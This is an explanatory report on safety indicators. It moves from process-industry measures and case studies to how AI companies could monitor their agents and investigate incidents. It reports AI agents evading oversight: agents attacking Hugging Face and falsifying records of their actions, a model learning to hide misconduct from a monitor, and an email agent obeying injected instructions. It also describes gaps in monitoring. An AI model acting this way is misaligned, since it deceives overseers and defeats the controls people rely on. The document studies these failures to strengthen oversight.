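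Rerunning OpenAI's agents with different instructions can help explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June. That depended on what staff knew, what they thought they had the authority to do and what they expected to happen if they stopped the test. An analyst could have asked them about this before the incident, but would have needed access to the company and honest answers.

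## Which measurements show whether safeguards are working?

Hazard analysis can identify the safeguards a company depends on, but those safeguards may later stop working. The process industries have developed measures meant to reveal this decay before an accident. Most are still counts or percentages, but they cover chemical releases and the condition of equipment, whereas the injury rate mainly covered falls and cuts.

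### Beyond the injury rate

Accidents at two BP refineries prompted much of this work. After the incidents at Grangemouth in 2000, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) worked with the chemical industry on a guide for companies, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), often called HSG254 after its catalogue number. After the accident at Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard for refineries and petrochemical plants. API published the standard in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754).

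The new measures did not immediately replace injury rates. The CITGO refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, had a major fire and a release of hydrofluoric acid in 2009. The following year, a trade association gave it two safety awards based on injury rates (CSB, 2012, hearing transcript).

### A pair of measures for each safeguard

HSE advises companies to start with the major accidents a site could have and list the systems that should prevent each one, such as maintenance, staff training and alarms. Managers then choose at least two measures for each system. A lagging indicator counts the times the system failed to achieve its purpose. A leading indicator tracks whether people are doing the tasks the system depends on. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

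The guide includes a worked example of a storage site with 160 tanks of chemicals such as petrol, acetone and sulphuric acid. One danger is overfilling a tank. For the site's instruments and alarms, the lagging indicator is the number that fail in use or during testing. The two leading indicators are the shares of tests and repairs that staff complete on schedule.

Each leading indicator also has a "tolerance", the point at which senior managers must investigate. A company might accept no overdue repairs, or it might allow a few. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the repairs, to set the tolerance, so that managers decide in advance when they will intervene.

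The two measures in a pair can conflict. If staff complete every scheduled task but failures continue, the tasks are probably the wrong ones. If staff neglect the tasks but few failures occur, HSE suspects that the company is tracking something unimportant. For example, it may be counting how many people finished their induction course when safety depends on training for a particular job.

The second pattern could also arise because failures are going unnoticed, or because the company has been lucky so far. An AI company that monitors few of its agents and knows of no incidents should not conclude that monitoring is unimportant.

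### Work done, faults found and failures in use

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins sorts the measures in HSE's guide into three types. The table applies them to a plant's alarms.

| Type of measure | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done on time | Share of alarm tests completed on schedule | Whether the alarms passed |
| Faults found in testing | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Whether the tests resemble a real emergency |
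| Faults revealed in use | Number of alarms that fail during operation | Whether the plant has needed its alarms often enough to expose faults |

Suppose a plant tests all 200 of its critical alarms on time and finds that 30 do not sound. Its completion rate is 100%, although 15% of its alarms were useless until someone repaired them. A second plant tests only 120 of its 200 alarms, but all 120 work. A manager who saw only the completion rates would think the first plant was safer. Hopkins notes that the Baker Panel's examples of routine monitoring all measured whether staff had done the work, not what they found.

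People can also record work they have not done. A supervisor at Texas City filled in the form for alarm checks that had not been done, so a count of completed forms would have included those checks.

Hopkins considers these types more useful than the labels "leading" and "lagging", which even experts apply inconsistently. Under HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails a routine test counts toward a leading indicator. But a failed test also shows that a safeguard was not working, and HSE's guide elsewhere treats it as lagging.

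The labels "leading" and "lagging" can also distract from what an indicator measures. The Baker Panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but Hopkins replies that the injury rate misled BP because it measured personal safety. The combined count of process accidents that the panel recommended was also a lagging indicator. Three HSE officials, Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008), soon took a similar view in *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators*, which advises companies not to worry much about which label fits, as long as the data give early warning that a safeguard is deteriorating.

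When faults in use are frequent enough to calculate a rate, Hopkins would give them priority, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. When they are too rare, he would look at test results and safety work, but only as far back in the chain of causes as necessary. His example is coal mines that respond to a high death rate with more safety audits. The audits are welcome, but if just as many miners die, nobody should conclude that the mines are safer.

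A company can sometimes turn a measure of work into a measure of results. Travers and colleagues suggest first measuring the share of staff who have taken a training course, then the share who perform the task safely when someone watches them. An AI company could likewise count how many on-call staff can halt a simulated test run instead of how many have completed incident training.

### The four tiers of RP 754

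The American standard arranges events in tiers by severity, from major releases at the top to everyday management at the bottom. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the industry-backed Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), explains the tiers using the thresholds from the standard's 2016 edition.

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
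| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including near misses | A relief valve opens to release excess pressure |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | An audit finds that staff are not following a procedure |

Deaths, evacuations and large chemical releases also belong in Tier 1. An injury counts only if the industrial process played a direct part in it. A worker's fall from a ladder at a process unit does not count unless a chemical release caused it. This rule keeps personal-safety accidents out of the figures. The 15 earlier start-ups at Texas City in which liquid rose above the range of the level instrument would probably belong in Tier 3.

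Companies divide the number of events in the first two tiers by hours worked so they can compare large and small sites. API's *Recommended Practice 754* describes these two tiers as suitable for nationwide public reporting and the other two as intended for internal use at individual facilities. The most direct information about the condition of the safeguards therefore usually stays within the company.

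### The Chemical Safety Board's criticism

At the CSB hearing, the board's director of recommendations, Manuel Gomez, praised the standard for getting companies to use process-safety measures and for including contractors, who accounted for all the deaths at Texas City. But he argued that Tier 1 and 2 events would be too rare at many sites to show whether safety was changing. A statistician the board had hired calculated that at many sites with 500 to 1,000 workers, the yearly rate would have to double before the figures could reliably show a change.

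Gomez wanted companies to count more kinds of events. For instance, the standard left out releases that took more than an hour to reach the threshold and most small fires at leaks that workers controlled with jets of steam. These events might be early signs of something worse, and including them would make the counts large enough to show trends.

He also objected that the lower tiers had no common definitions. Keim, an ExxonMobil engineer who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, explained in slides that each company defines its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4. Gomez compared this to a grading system in which one company's A could be another's C minus. The arrangement lets a site choose measures that fit the safeguards it has, but it leaves regulators and neighbours unable to tell which sites have the weakest safeguards.

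The union had left the committee in August 2009, protesting that company managers heavily outnumbered other members. The board closed its recommendation in October 2022, after API issued a third edition of the standard that made severity weighting compulsory. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepts that the standard contains the indicators the board had asked for, but notes that the committee still lacked regulators, environmental groups and scientific specialists. It does not revisit the problem of small numbers.

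### Do these measures predict or prevent accidents?

There is little evidence that these measures predict or reduce major accidents. Travers and colleagues reported very positive feedback from companies that had adopted HSE's approach, but called this feedback informal and planned further work to confirm the size of the benefit. Much of the benefit came from choosing the measures, which led companies to notice weaknesses in their safeguards. A company might therefore benefit from this process even if the resulting measurements don't predict accidents well.

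In 2012 Gomez told the CSB hearing that he knew of no published study that had rigorously shown one indicator to be better than another. Companies held most of the data needed for such a study. A colleague said there was some evidence of improvement where regulators and companies in other countries used indicators together. Equipment could have improved or inspections become stricter at the same time, so an improvement would not show that the indicators caused it.

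IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading measures do not necessarily predict the future any more than lagging ones do. The American mining records offer limited support for this, since near misses predicted fatal accidents only weakly.

Gomez did not think companies should wait for better statistics. Some gaskets change colour when hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, leaks through them, and he pointed out that nobody needs a study to justify repairing a gasket that has changed colour. This is a good argument for acting on bad results, but good results do not establish that a site is safe, since the company may be measuring the wrong safeguards.

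### Risk and control indicators for AI

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, have proposed a system of indicators for AI developers. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want a company to begin by stating its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model could be, and key control indicators, which measure how well the protections work. The two kinds form pairs:

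if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold to keep the risk within the tolerance

In a fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The company must then reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If it cannot do so, it must pause development until it can. For protections against misuse, the control indicator could be the number of successful jailbreaks in real use each month.

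The proposal connects a measurement to a decision before anyone knows the result, much as an error budget does for an online service. Its weak point is converting a benchmark score into a probability of damage, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is still difficult. A control indicator may also combine the effects of several protections in one number, which could hide a shared cause that would disable them all. The paper recommends roles and procedures for organisational matters, such as who responds to a warning, but gives no indicators for them.

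Most of the SaferAI team later scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on this framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds depended on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The researchers applied their own organisation's framework. They also scored only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score.

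### Indicators that test a safety case

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, takes a different approach for driverless cars. It requires companies to use safety performance indicators to check whether their safety case remains true once the vehicles are on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a measurement, with a threshold, that supports or refutes a particular claim in the safety case.

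Suppose a car's camera misses 1% of pedestrians. This alone does not show whether the car is safe, because other sensors may detect those pedestrians. The miss rate becomes a safety performance indicator once the safety case includes a claim about how often the camera may miss someone. If the rate exceeds that limit, the claim is false and the company must find out what it overlooked. Some limits make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident might be the one it allows or the start of a trend.

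Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim in a safety case can be false while its indicator looks fine. A safety case is also so large that companies can attach indicators to only some of its claims. The researchers propose checks on the indicators, including one that flags an accident if no indicator lower in the safety case had crossed its threshold beforehand, which would mean those indicators had failed to give warning. The proposal is at an early stage, and the paper does not test it on real vehicles.

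This approach suits organisational safeguards better than the SaferAI pairs do, because a claim can be about people. For example, an AI company might claim that its on-call staff can begin stopping a dangerous test within 30 minutes of an alert. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert, which would have refuted such a claim. The SaferAI framework has the advantage of tying protections to a model's abilities, so a company must strengthen them as its models improve.

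### A worked set for an AI developer

The table shows how an AI company could apply these ideas to the agents it uses and tests internally. Some information about the first two measures is public. The other four are illustrations, and companies may already track some of them privately.

| Measure | Type | Data source | How someone could game it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that is monitored | Safety work | Records of all agent runs, compared with the monitor's records | Leave test runs out of the total, or count a monitor that rarely flags anything | Partly public: OpenAI has described its coverage in general terms |
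| Time from first misbehaviour to detection | Fault in use | Logs that investigators examine after an incident | Start the clock at the first alert | Partly public: dates are available for some incidents |
| Alerts closed without action | Fault found in testing, if a second reviewer rechecks a sample | Alert records and the second reviewer's findings | Make the monitor less sensitive, or take a trivial action before closing each alert | Illustration |
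| Exceptions granted to safety rules | Safety work left undone | Approval records, compared with agents' actual permissions | Rewrite the rule, or grant one exception that covers everything | Illustration |
| Overdue fixes | Safety work | The company's list of known faults and their deadlines | Extend deadlines, or close a fault without checking the repair | Illustration |
| Results of shutdown drills | Fault found in testing | Timed exercises with simulated alerts | Warn staff beforehand, or choose an easy scenario | Illustration |

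A company could report a high overall monitoring rate and still leave its most dangerous work unmonitored. Suppose its agents work for a million hours in a month and it monitors 98% of them. The other 20,000 hours could all be hacking tests in which the company has switched off the usual filters. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this kind before the Hugging Face intrusion. The company should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of work, starting with the most hazardous.

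It should also test the monitor. Staff could plant examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the monitor misses. If it catches only 60% of them, 40% of such misconduct would go undetected even if the monitor checked every record. Anthropic found such a weakness when some of its new monitors missed the PyPI attack.

Detection time has a different problem, because a company can measure it only for incidents it has found. Staff first noticed the misuse of OpenAI's internal service about 36 days after the first known instance. Suppose another company has detected three incidents, each within an hour, and then searches old records and finds a fourth that went unnoticed for 72 days, as Anthropic's false police tip did. The search raises its average detection time from an hour or less to about 18 days. Managers should see the number of records searched alongside the detection time,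 or they will have a reason to discourage such searches.

The share of alerts that staff close without action is hard to interpret on its own, because a high share could mean that staff are ignoring warnings or that the monitor raises many false alarms. A second review can separate these explanations. Suppose staff close 950 of 1,000 alerts without action, and a reviewer who does not know the original decisions rechecks 100 of the 950. If the reviewer finds four that staff should have acted on, staff probably missed about 38 in total, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 10 to 94. The company could then check whether the mistakes had something in common, such as a shortage of reviewers at night.

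Managers at HSE's storage site track the share of plant changes that someone authorised before work began, because late approvals are a sign of rushed changes. An AI company could similarly track the share of changes to agents' permissions that someone authorised in advance, and record how long each exception lasts. One exception that stays open for a year may be more dangerous than 20 that last an hour. But the bank's shared account would count as an exception only if the bank had a rule against giving its email agent payment rights.

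The last two measures are closely related, because a company may mark a fault as closed without checking that the repair worked. A shutdown drill can test the repair by repeating the failure that led to it. The drill should also continue until every copy of the test has stopped, rather than end when the order to stop is given.

None of these measures would have directly revealed the unknown flaws that let OpenAI's agents escape through the software-installation service, but together they would have had a better chance of exposing the missing monitors and the slow response. Indicators track safeguards that somebody has already identified, so the company still needs hazard analysis and open-ended testing to find the others.

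### Gaming and pay

Once a measure affects someone's pay or reputation, that person has a reason to improve the number without improving safety. Hopkins thinks measures of safety activity are especially vulnerable because people can manipulate them in good conscience. A manager who must train more staff can shorten the course, and one who must close more audit findings can accept weaker repairs. Understating how often equipment fails usually requires some dishonesty, so Hopkins considers failure rates harder to manipulate.

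This advantage may be smaller for AI systems. If a company trains a model to avoid triggering a monitor, the model may learn to hide its misconduct, as happened by accident at Google. The failure count then falls even though everyone at the company reports it honestly.

People can also change a number by changing the definition behind it. The BP refinery at Texas City later began tracking near misses, and its staff found that one definition produced about 23,000 a year and another only a few hundred, according to the chairman of the board at the CSB hearing. The Baker Panel needed a detailed list to define even a fire. The list included soot inside a distillation tower but excluded a burning rubbish bin in an office. An AI company would have to be equally precise about what counts as an alert, an exception or the start of an incident. It could also have software record these events, as some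 energy companies do with alarms, so that nobody has to decide whether to report them.

Hopkins still wants pay to depend partly on process safety, as the Baker Panel recommended. A bonus can strongly influence people even when little money is at stake. Safety counted for little in the bonus at BP's Texas City refinery, yet the reported injury rate fell so far that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce in 2004. Hopkins thinks the bonus worked partly as praise, because managers took it as a sign that they had done well. It could have helped process safety if BP had tied it to leaks and faulty alarms.

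Hopkins recommends giving each senior manager safety goals that fit what that person controls. A personnel manager has little influence over gas leaks but can make sure critical jobs are filled. The goals need not be numerical. At one company he studied, the chief executive set objectives for each senior manager and judged whether the manager had met most of them, met them all or exceeded them. When a number is poor, Hopkins would first ask why. The team may lack the people to do the work, and cutting its pay would only encourage it to hide the backlog.

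An AI company could make its finance chief responsible for funding enough staff to review alerts, and its head of research responsible for stopping tests when the security team asks. The board could judge the head of research on this partly by running an unannounced drill during a busy week before a launch, when stopping a test would be most disruptive.

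## Can warnings and safety culture be judged reliably?

Some of the most useful warnings do not fit any measure a company has chosen in advance. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins notes that the events preceding an accident can be too unusual and ill-defined to serve as indicators, and gives the cold-temperature incident before the Longford explosion as an example. Nobody would have tracked such incidents, and a count of one would have meant little. To recognize the warning, someone had to ask why the equipment had become so cold and what that might do to the steel.

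An AI company might find that one of its agents has written down the address of a server it should have no way of knowing. This could be a harmless guess or the first sign of an escape, and staff have to decide which with no trend to compare it against.

### How organisations absorb warnings

Hopkins cites research by the British sociologist Barry Turner for the claim that virtually every major accident follows warning signs that could have prevented it if heeded. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner described an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about a hazard. This often happens because the information is scattered among several groups. People may also dismiss complaints from outsiders. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing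 144 people. A local council engineer had warned about the danger to the school three years earlier.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to suffer heat damage, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. As more damage appeared, they widened the range of damage they considered normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" and stressed that most of the people involved were following the rules.

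The night before Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because of the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that when asked to quantify his concern, he could not. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

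Turner's account fits the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident better, because different teams there had different parts of the warning. Vaughan's fits the start-ups at Texas City, where operators routinely filled the tower above the level its gauge could measure. Someone has to collect the information when it is scattered, but when a team's standards drift, someone from outside has to ask why the team now accepts a result it treated as a fault a year ago.

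### What hindsight does to a warning

Both books start from disasters, so they are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, then asked how likely each outcome had been. People generally gave a higher probability to the outcome they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

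Hindsight also hides false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plants are about to have a major accident, and that all 10 have recently had an unexplained instrument reading. So have 30% of the other 990 plants, or 297. An investigator who studies the accidents will find the warning every time. But a manager who sees it beforehand faces only this risk:

10 ÷ (10 + 297) ≈ 3%

That is three times the average risk, which may well justify an inspection, but it does not mean that a manager who kept the plant running was reckless.

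One way to reduce the problem is to look at sites that have not had an accident. The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found serious deficiencies at each, although only Texas City had exploded. This suggests that the weaknesses were real and that investigators did not see them only because they knew of an explosion. It also shows that such weaknesses can exist without causing a disaster, at least for a time. But the panel knew about Texas City when it visited the other refineries, so it may have judged them more harshly.

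An AI company could test its own judgement more directly. It could mix old alerts that preceded serious incidents with harmless ones, remove the outcomes, and ask reviewers who did not know the cases which alerts they would have acted on. If reviewers picked out the serious alerts no better than chance, the company would have little reason to blame the staff who missed them and good reason to improve the information in its alerts.

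### Culture surveys at nuclear plants

An organisation's general attitude to safety might be easier to judge than single warnings. Strauch (2015) describes culture as deep-seated because it consists of beliefs and habits that a group has built up over time. Surveys measure what employees say about their workplace, which is more superficial. Many researchers call this "safety climate".

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether employees' answers to a safety culture survey were related to performance at American nuclear sites. The 2010 survey covered 63 sites, 97% of those in operation, and produced 2,876 usable replies, an average of 46 per site. Employees rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged each site's answers and compared them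 with 11 measures of performance from 2010 and 2011.

The table shows six of these measures. Lower values are better for all six. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which the measure falls as survey scores rise. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | Correlation in the same year | Correlation a year later |
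|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that people reported to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01* | −0.25* |

Over both years, 13 of the 22 correlations for the overall score were statistically significant. Chance would produce about one, although some of the measures overlap. Worker accidents were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year, though the second-year correlation was close to significant. The survey was therefore a better guide to how well a plant was running than to personal safety.

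The relationships are too weak to say much about one plant. If two measures follow bell-shaped distributions, the chance that a site in the worse half on one is also in the worse half on the other is:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here r is the absolute value of the correlation, and the angle is in radians. For shutdowns a year later, the chance is about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even for impurities, the strongest result in the table, it is only 65%.

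Morrow and colleagues warn that a single survey cannot show that safety culture caused nuclear plants' performance. Some plants may have had persistent problems that lowered both their survey scores and their performance. The researchers know of no established score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. No plant in the study had a nuclear disaster, so the survey predicted lesser problems, such as shutdowns.

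### Gas leaks offshore

Offshore platforms offer a test closer to process safety, because an oil or gas leak can start a major accident. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik et al., 2011) used 2,188 survey replies from an oil and gas company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

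Worse scores were also associated with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Leaks may have made workers more critical, or poor conditions may have caused both the leaks and the worse scores. Managers already know how many leaks they have had, so a survey helps them forecast leaks only if it adds information that last year's count doesn't provide.

Much of the research has the same problem. Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, note that most studies compare a survey with injuries or behaviour from before the survey. However, studies that compare surveys with later outcomes also find a link. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues, in *Safety climate and work conditions related to acute spills and hydrocarbon leaks*, found some support for such a link using 49,500 replies from eight offshore surveys between 2001 and 2015.

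### Snorre A and other surveys that gave no warning

In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian platform run by Statoil, and nearly caused a major accident. According to World Oil (2008), helicopters took most of the crew to nearby platforms after the main power was cut. About 35 people stayed and broke several safety rules to restore the power. They then mixed drilling mud and pumped it into the well until the flow stopped.

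Workers on Snorre A answered a safety culture survey the year before its blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. The results did not predict what the investigators found, and the two sets of findings pointed in opposite directions, according to a summary in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022).

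Boskeljon-Horst and her colleagues had a similar opportunity when they surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. Thirty-one of its 76 members replied. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace. The descriptions formed a "ladder" from "pathological", the worst, to "generative", the best. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a lamp post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

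The survey had rated the squadron as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and how it handled rule-breaking, but the accident investigators named both as causes. In the survey, 32% of respondents had said that people also broke rules for operational advantage, and 26% had said that crews could refuse a risky training mission but never did. The researchers used the most common answer to each question as the squadron's result, so these minority answers did not affect the rating, even though they were the most useful as warnings.

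The paper's title overstates its evidence, because one accident cannot establish that good scores predict bad outcomes. The researchers also had to decide which survey topic each of the investigators' findings matched. The investigators knew an accident had happened, so they had reason to look for faults the squadron's members had not considered important.

A slightly larger test had mixed results. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined whether surveys could have warned managers of three serious close calls on Norwegian installations. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier, and the trends were so small that managers might not have acted on them.

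These failures are consistent with the nuclear results. A survey that puts a plant in the correct half 59% of the time will be wrong about many plants. But culture assessments can also warn of real danger, as the one at Texas City did a few months before the explosion. A bad result is therefore a reason to investigate.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Researchers would find it hard to validate a culture survey by comparing leading AI developers, because there are so few of them. With 63 nuclear sites, a correlation of about 0.25 was enough for statistical significance. With six companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.81, much stronger than any link between culture and performance in the nuclear study. An earlier study of 13 offshore installations, which Morrow and colleagues discuss, found correlations in the expected direction but had too few sites to confirm them. A large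 AI company could compare its teams instead, perhaps by checking whether low survey scores come before missed alerts or overdue repairs.

Staff complaints are another source of evidence, and the nuclear study gives some reason to take them seriously. Sites where employees saw less of a "questioning attitude" (a readiness to spot and report problems) tended to have more concerns reported to the regulator in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that people may go to the regulator when they lose confidence in their employer's procedures.

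An absence of complaints is harder to interpret, because employees may be content or afraid to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which criticising the company could cost them their vested shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, but former employees could not have been sure of that when deciding whether to speak. Current employees who hold shares could also lose money if a public warning damages the company.

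Resignations are similarly hard to judge, because people leave for many reasons and those who speak out are not a random sample. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His view is worth hearing because he knew the company well and gave up an influential job, but the statement is too general to identify a failing safeguard. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, a claim an investigator could check against the company's records.

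The emails from two OpenAI employees are stronger evidence because they described a particular gap in monitoring before the Hugging Face intrusion happened. However, outsiders do not know how many other warnings executives received, or how many of those turned out to be wrong.

An investigator can therefore learn more from what employees say than from how many complain. One engineer who can say which monitor is missing may be more useful than 50 employees who feel that the company is heading in the wrong direction, though 50 such complaints would be a good reason to investigate.

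### Confidential reporting of near misses

Aviation collects such accounts before an accident through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses and hazards. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim explain why it works in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study of reporting in nine American industries.

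The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the reporting system over to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to penalise anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. NASA regularly sends out feedback on hazards, and the reports have revealed information that no other source contained.

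A single report can be useful even if no one knows how common the problem is. If a pilot explains that two runway signs are easy to confuse, the airport can change the signs. But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since it may rise only because people have come to trust the reporting system.

Copying the design does not guarantee success. America's railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. The companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models. Unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI also causes harm in many industries, so the people who notice a problem may have no connection with the developer.

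Near misses still matter because they greatly outnumber accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Legal reporting duties mostly cover serious harm, so much of the information about less serious incidents has to come from voluntary reports. An AI reporting scheme would need to define a near miss clearly, or it could fill up with complaints about ordinary product faults.

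Wei and Heim also find that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. People will not volunteer their mistakes to someone who may fine them, but a confidential scheme does little to hold a company responsible. Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to keep fewer records, which makes later investigations harder.

### Finding the causes of an AI agent's actions

To explain reported incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that accident investigators use for human error. They consider three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including the software around the model. Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides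 or acts.

Suppose the bank's agent obeys a malicious email and makes a payment. The email and the agent's unnecessary access to payments are contextual factors. A filter that missed the hidden instructions is a system factor. Treating the email as an order from the bank is a cognitive error. Each suggests a different repair, and removing the agent's access to payments would help even if nobody could explain its mistake.

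To test these explanations, investigators need records of the agent's actions and reasoning, documents about the system, and details of its tools. Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues want developers, and the companies that use their models, to keep it and give it to investigators on request. The records also need protection from the agents. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during the Hugging Face incident. An October 2026 article listed in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security.

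Even a complete record can be ambiguous. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' behaviour, points out that one bad action does not prove a model has harmful aims. Researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. For example, a model might delete a file because it misunderstood an instruction. Investigators could test for this by running the model again with a clearer instruction and checking whether it still deletes the file.

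Before its researchers examined the Hugging Face incident, the nonprofit METR had collected 44 cases in which agents at leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and, separately, on how much it did to avoid detection. These ratings are judgements, but they let readers distinguish an agent that openly took a forbidden shortcut from one that took one and erased the evidence.

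### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that companies record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

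The first group covers what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group covers causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned fixes address those causes or only the symptoms.

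Investigators need a great deal of access to answer these questions. METR wants them to be able to run the models, recreate the circumstances, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, the company would retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

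Wijk and colleagues' investigation the next month was of the narrower kind and did not cover the causes in training. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compares this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting a crash inquiry, which he thinks would make the public furious.

METR's questions are mainly about the agents, but investigators could also use the proposed staff interviews to find out why people let the test continue. They could ask, for example, whether staff had raised similar alarms before and what happened when they did.

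## Who examines AI companies as organisations, and what have they found?

Outsiders can also examine a company before anything has gone wrong, as the Baker Panel did at the four BP refineries where no explosion had occurred. An entity-level assessment covers a company's practices and internal use of AI, whereas most evaluations test one model, usually shortly before its release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so an evaluation tied to public releases would not have covered it.

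### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used AI, how they monitored it and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

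The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR divided this into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

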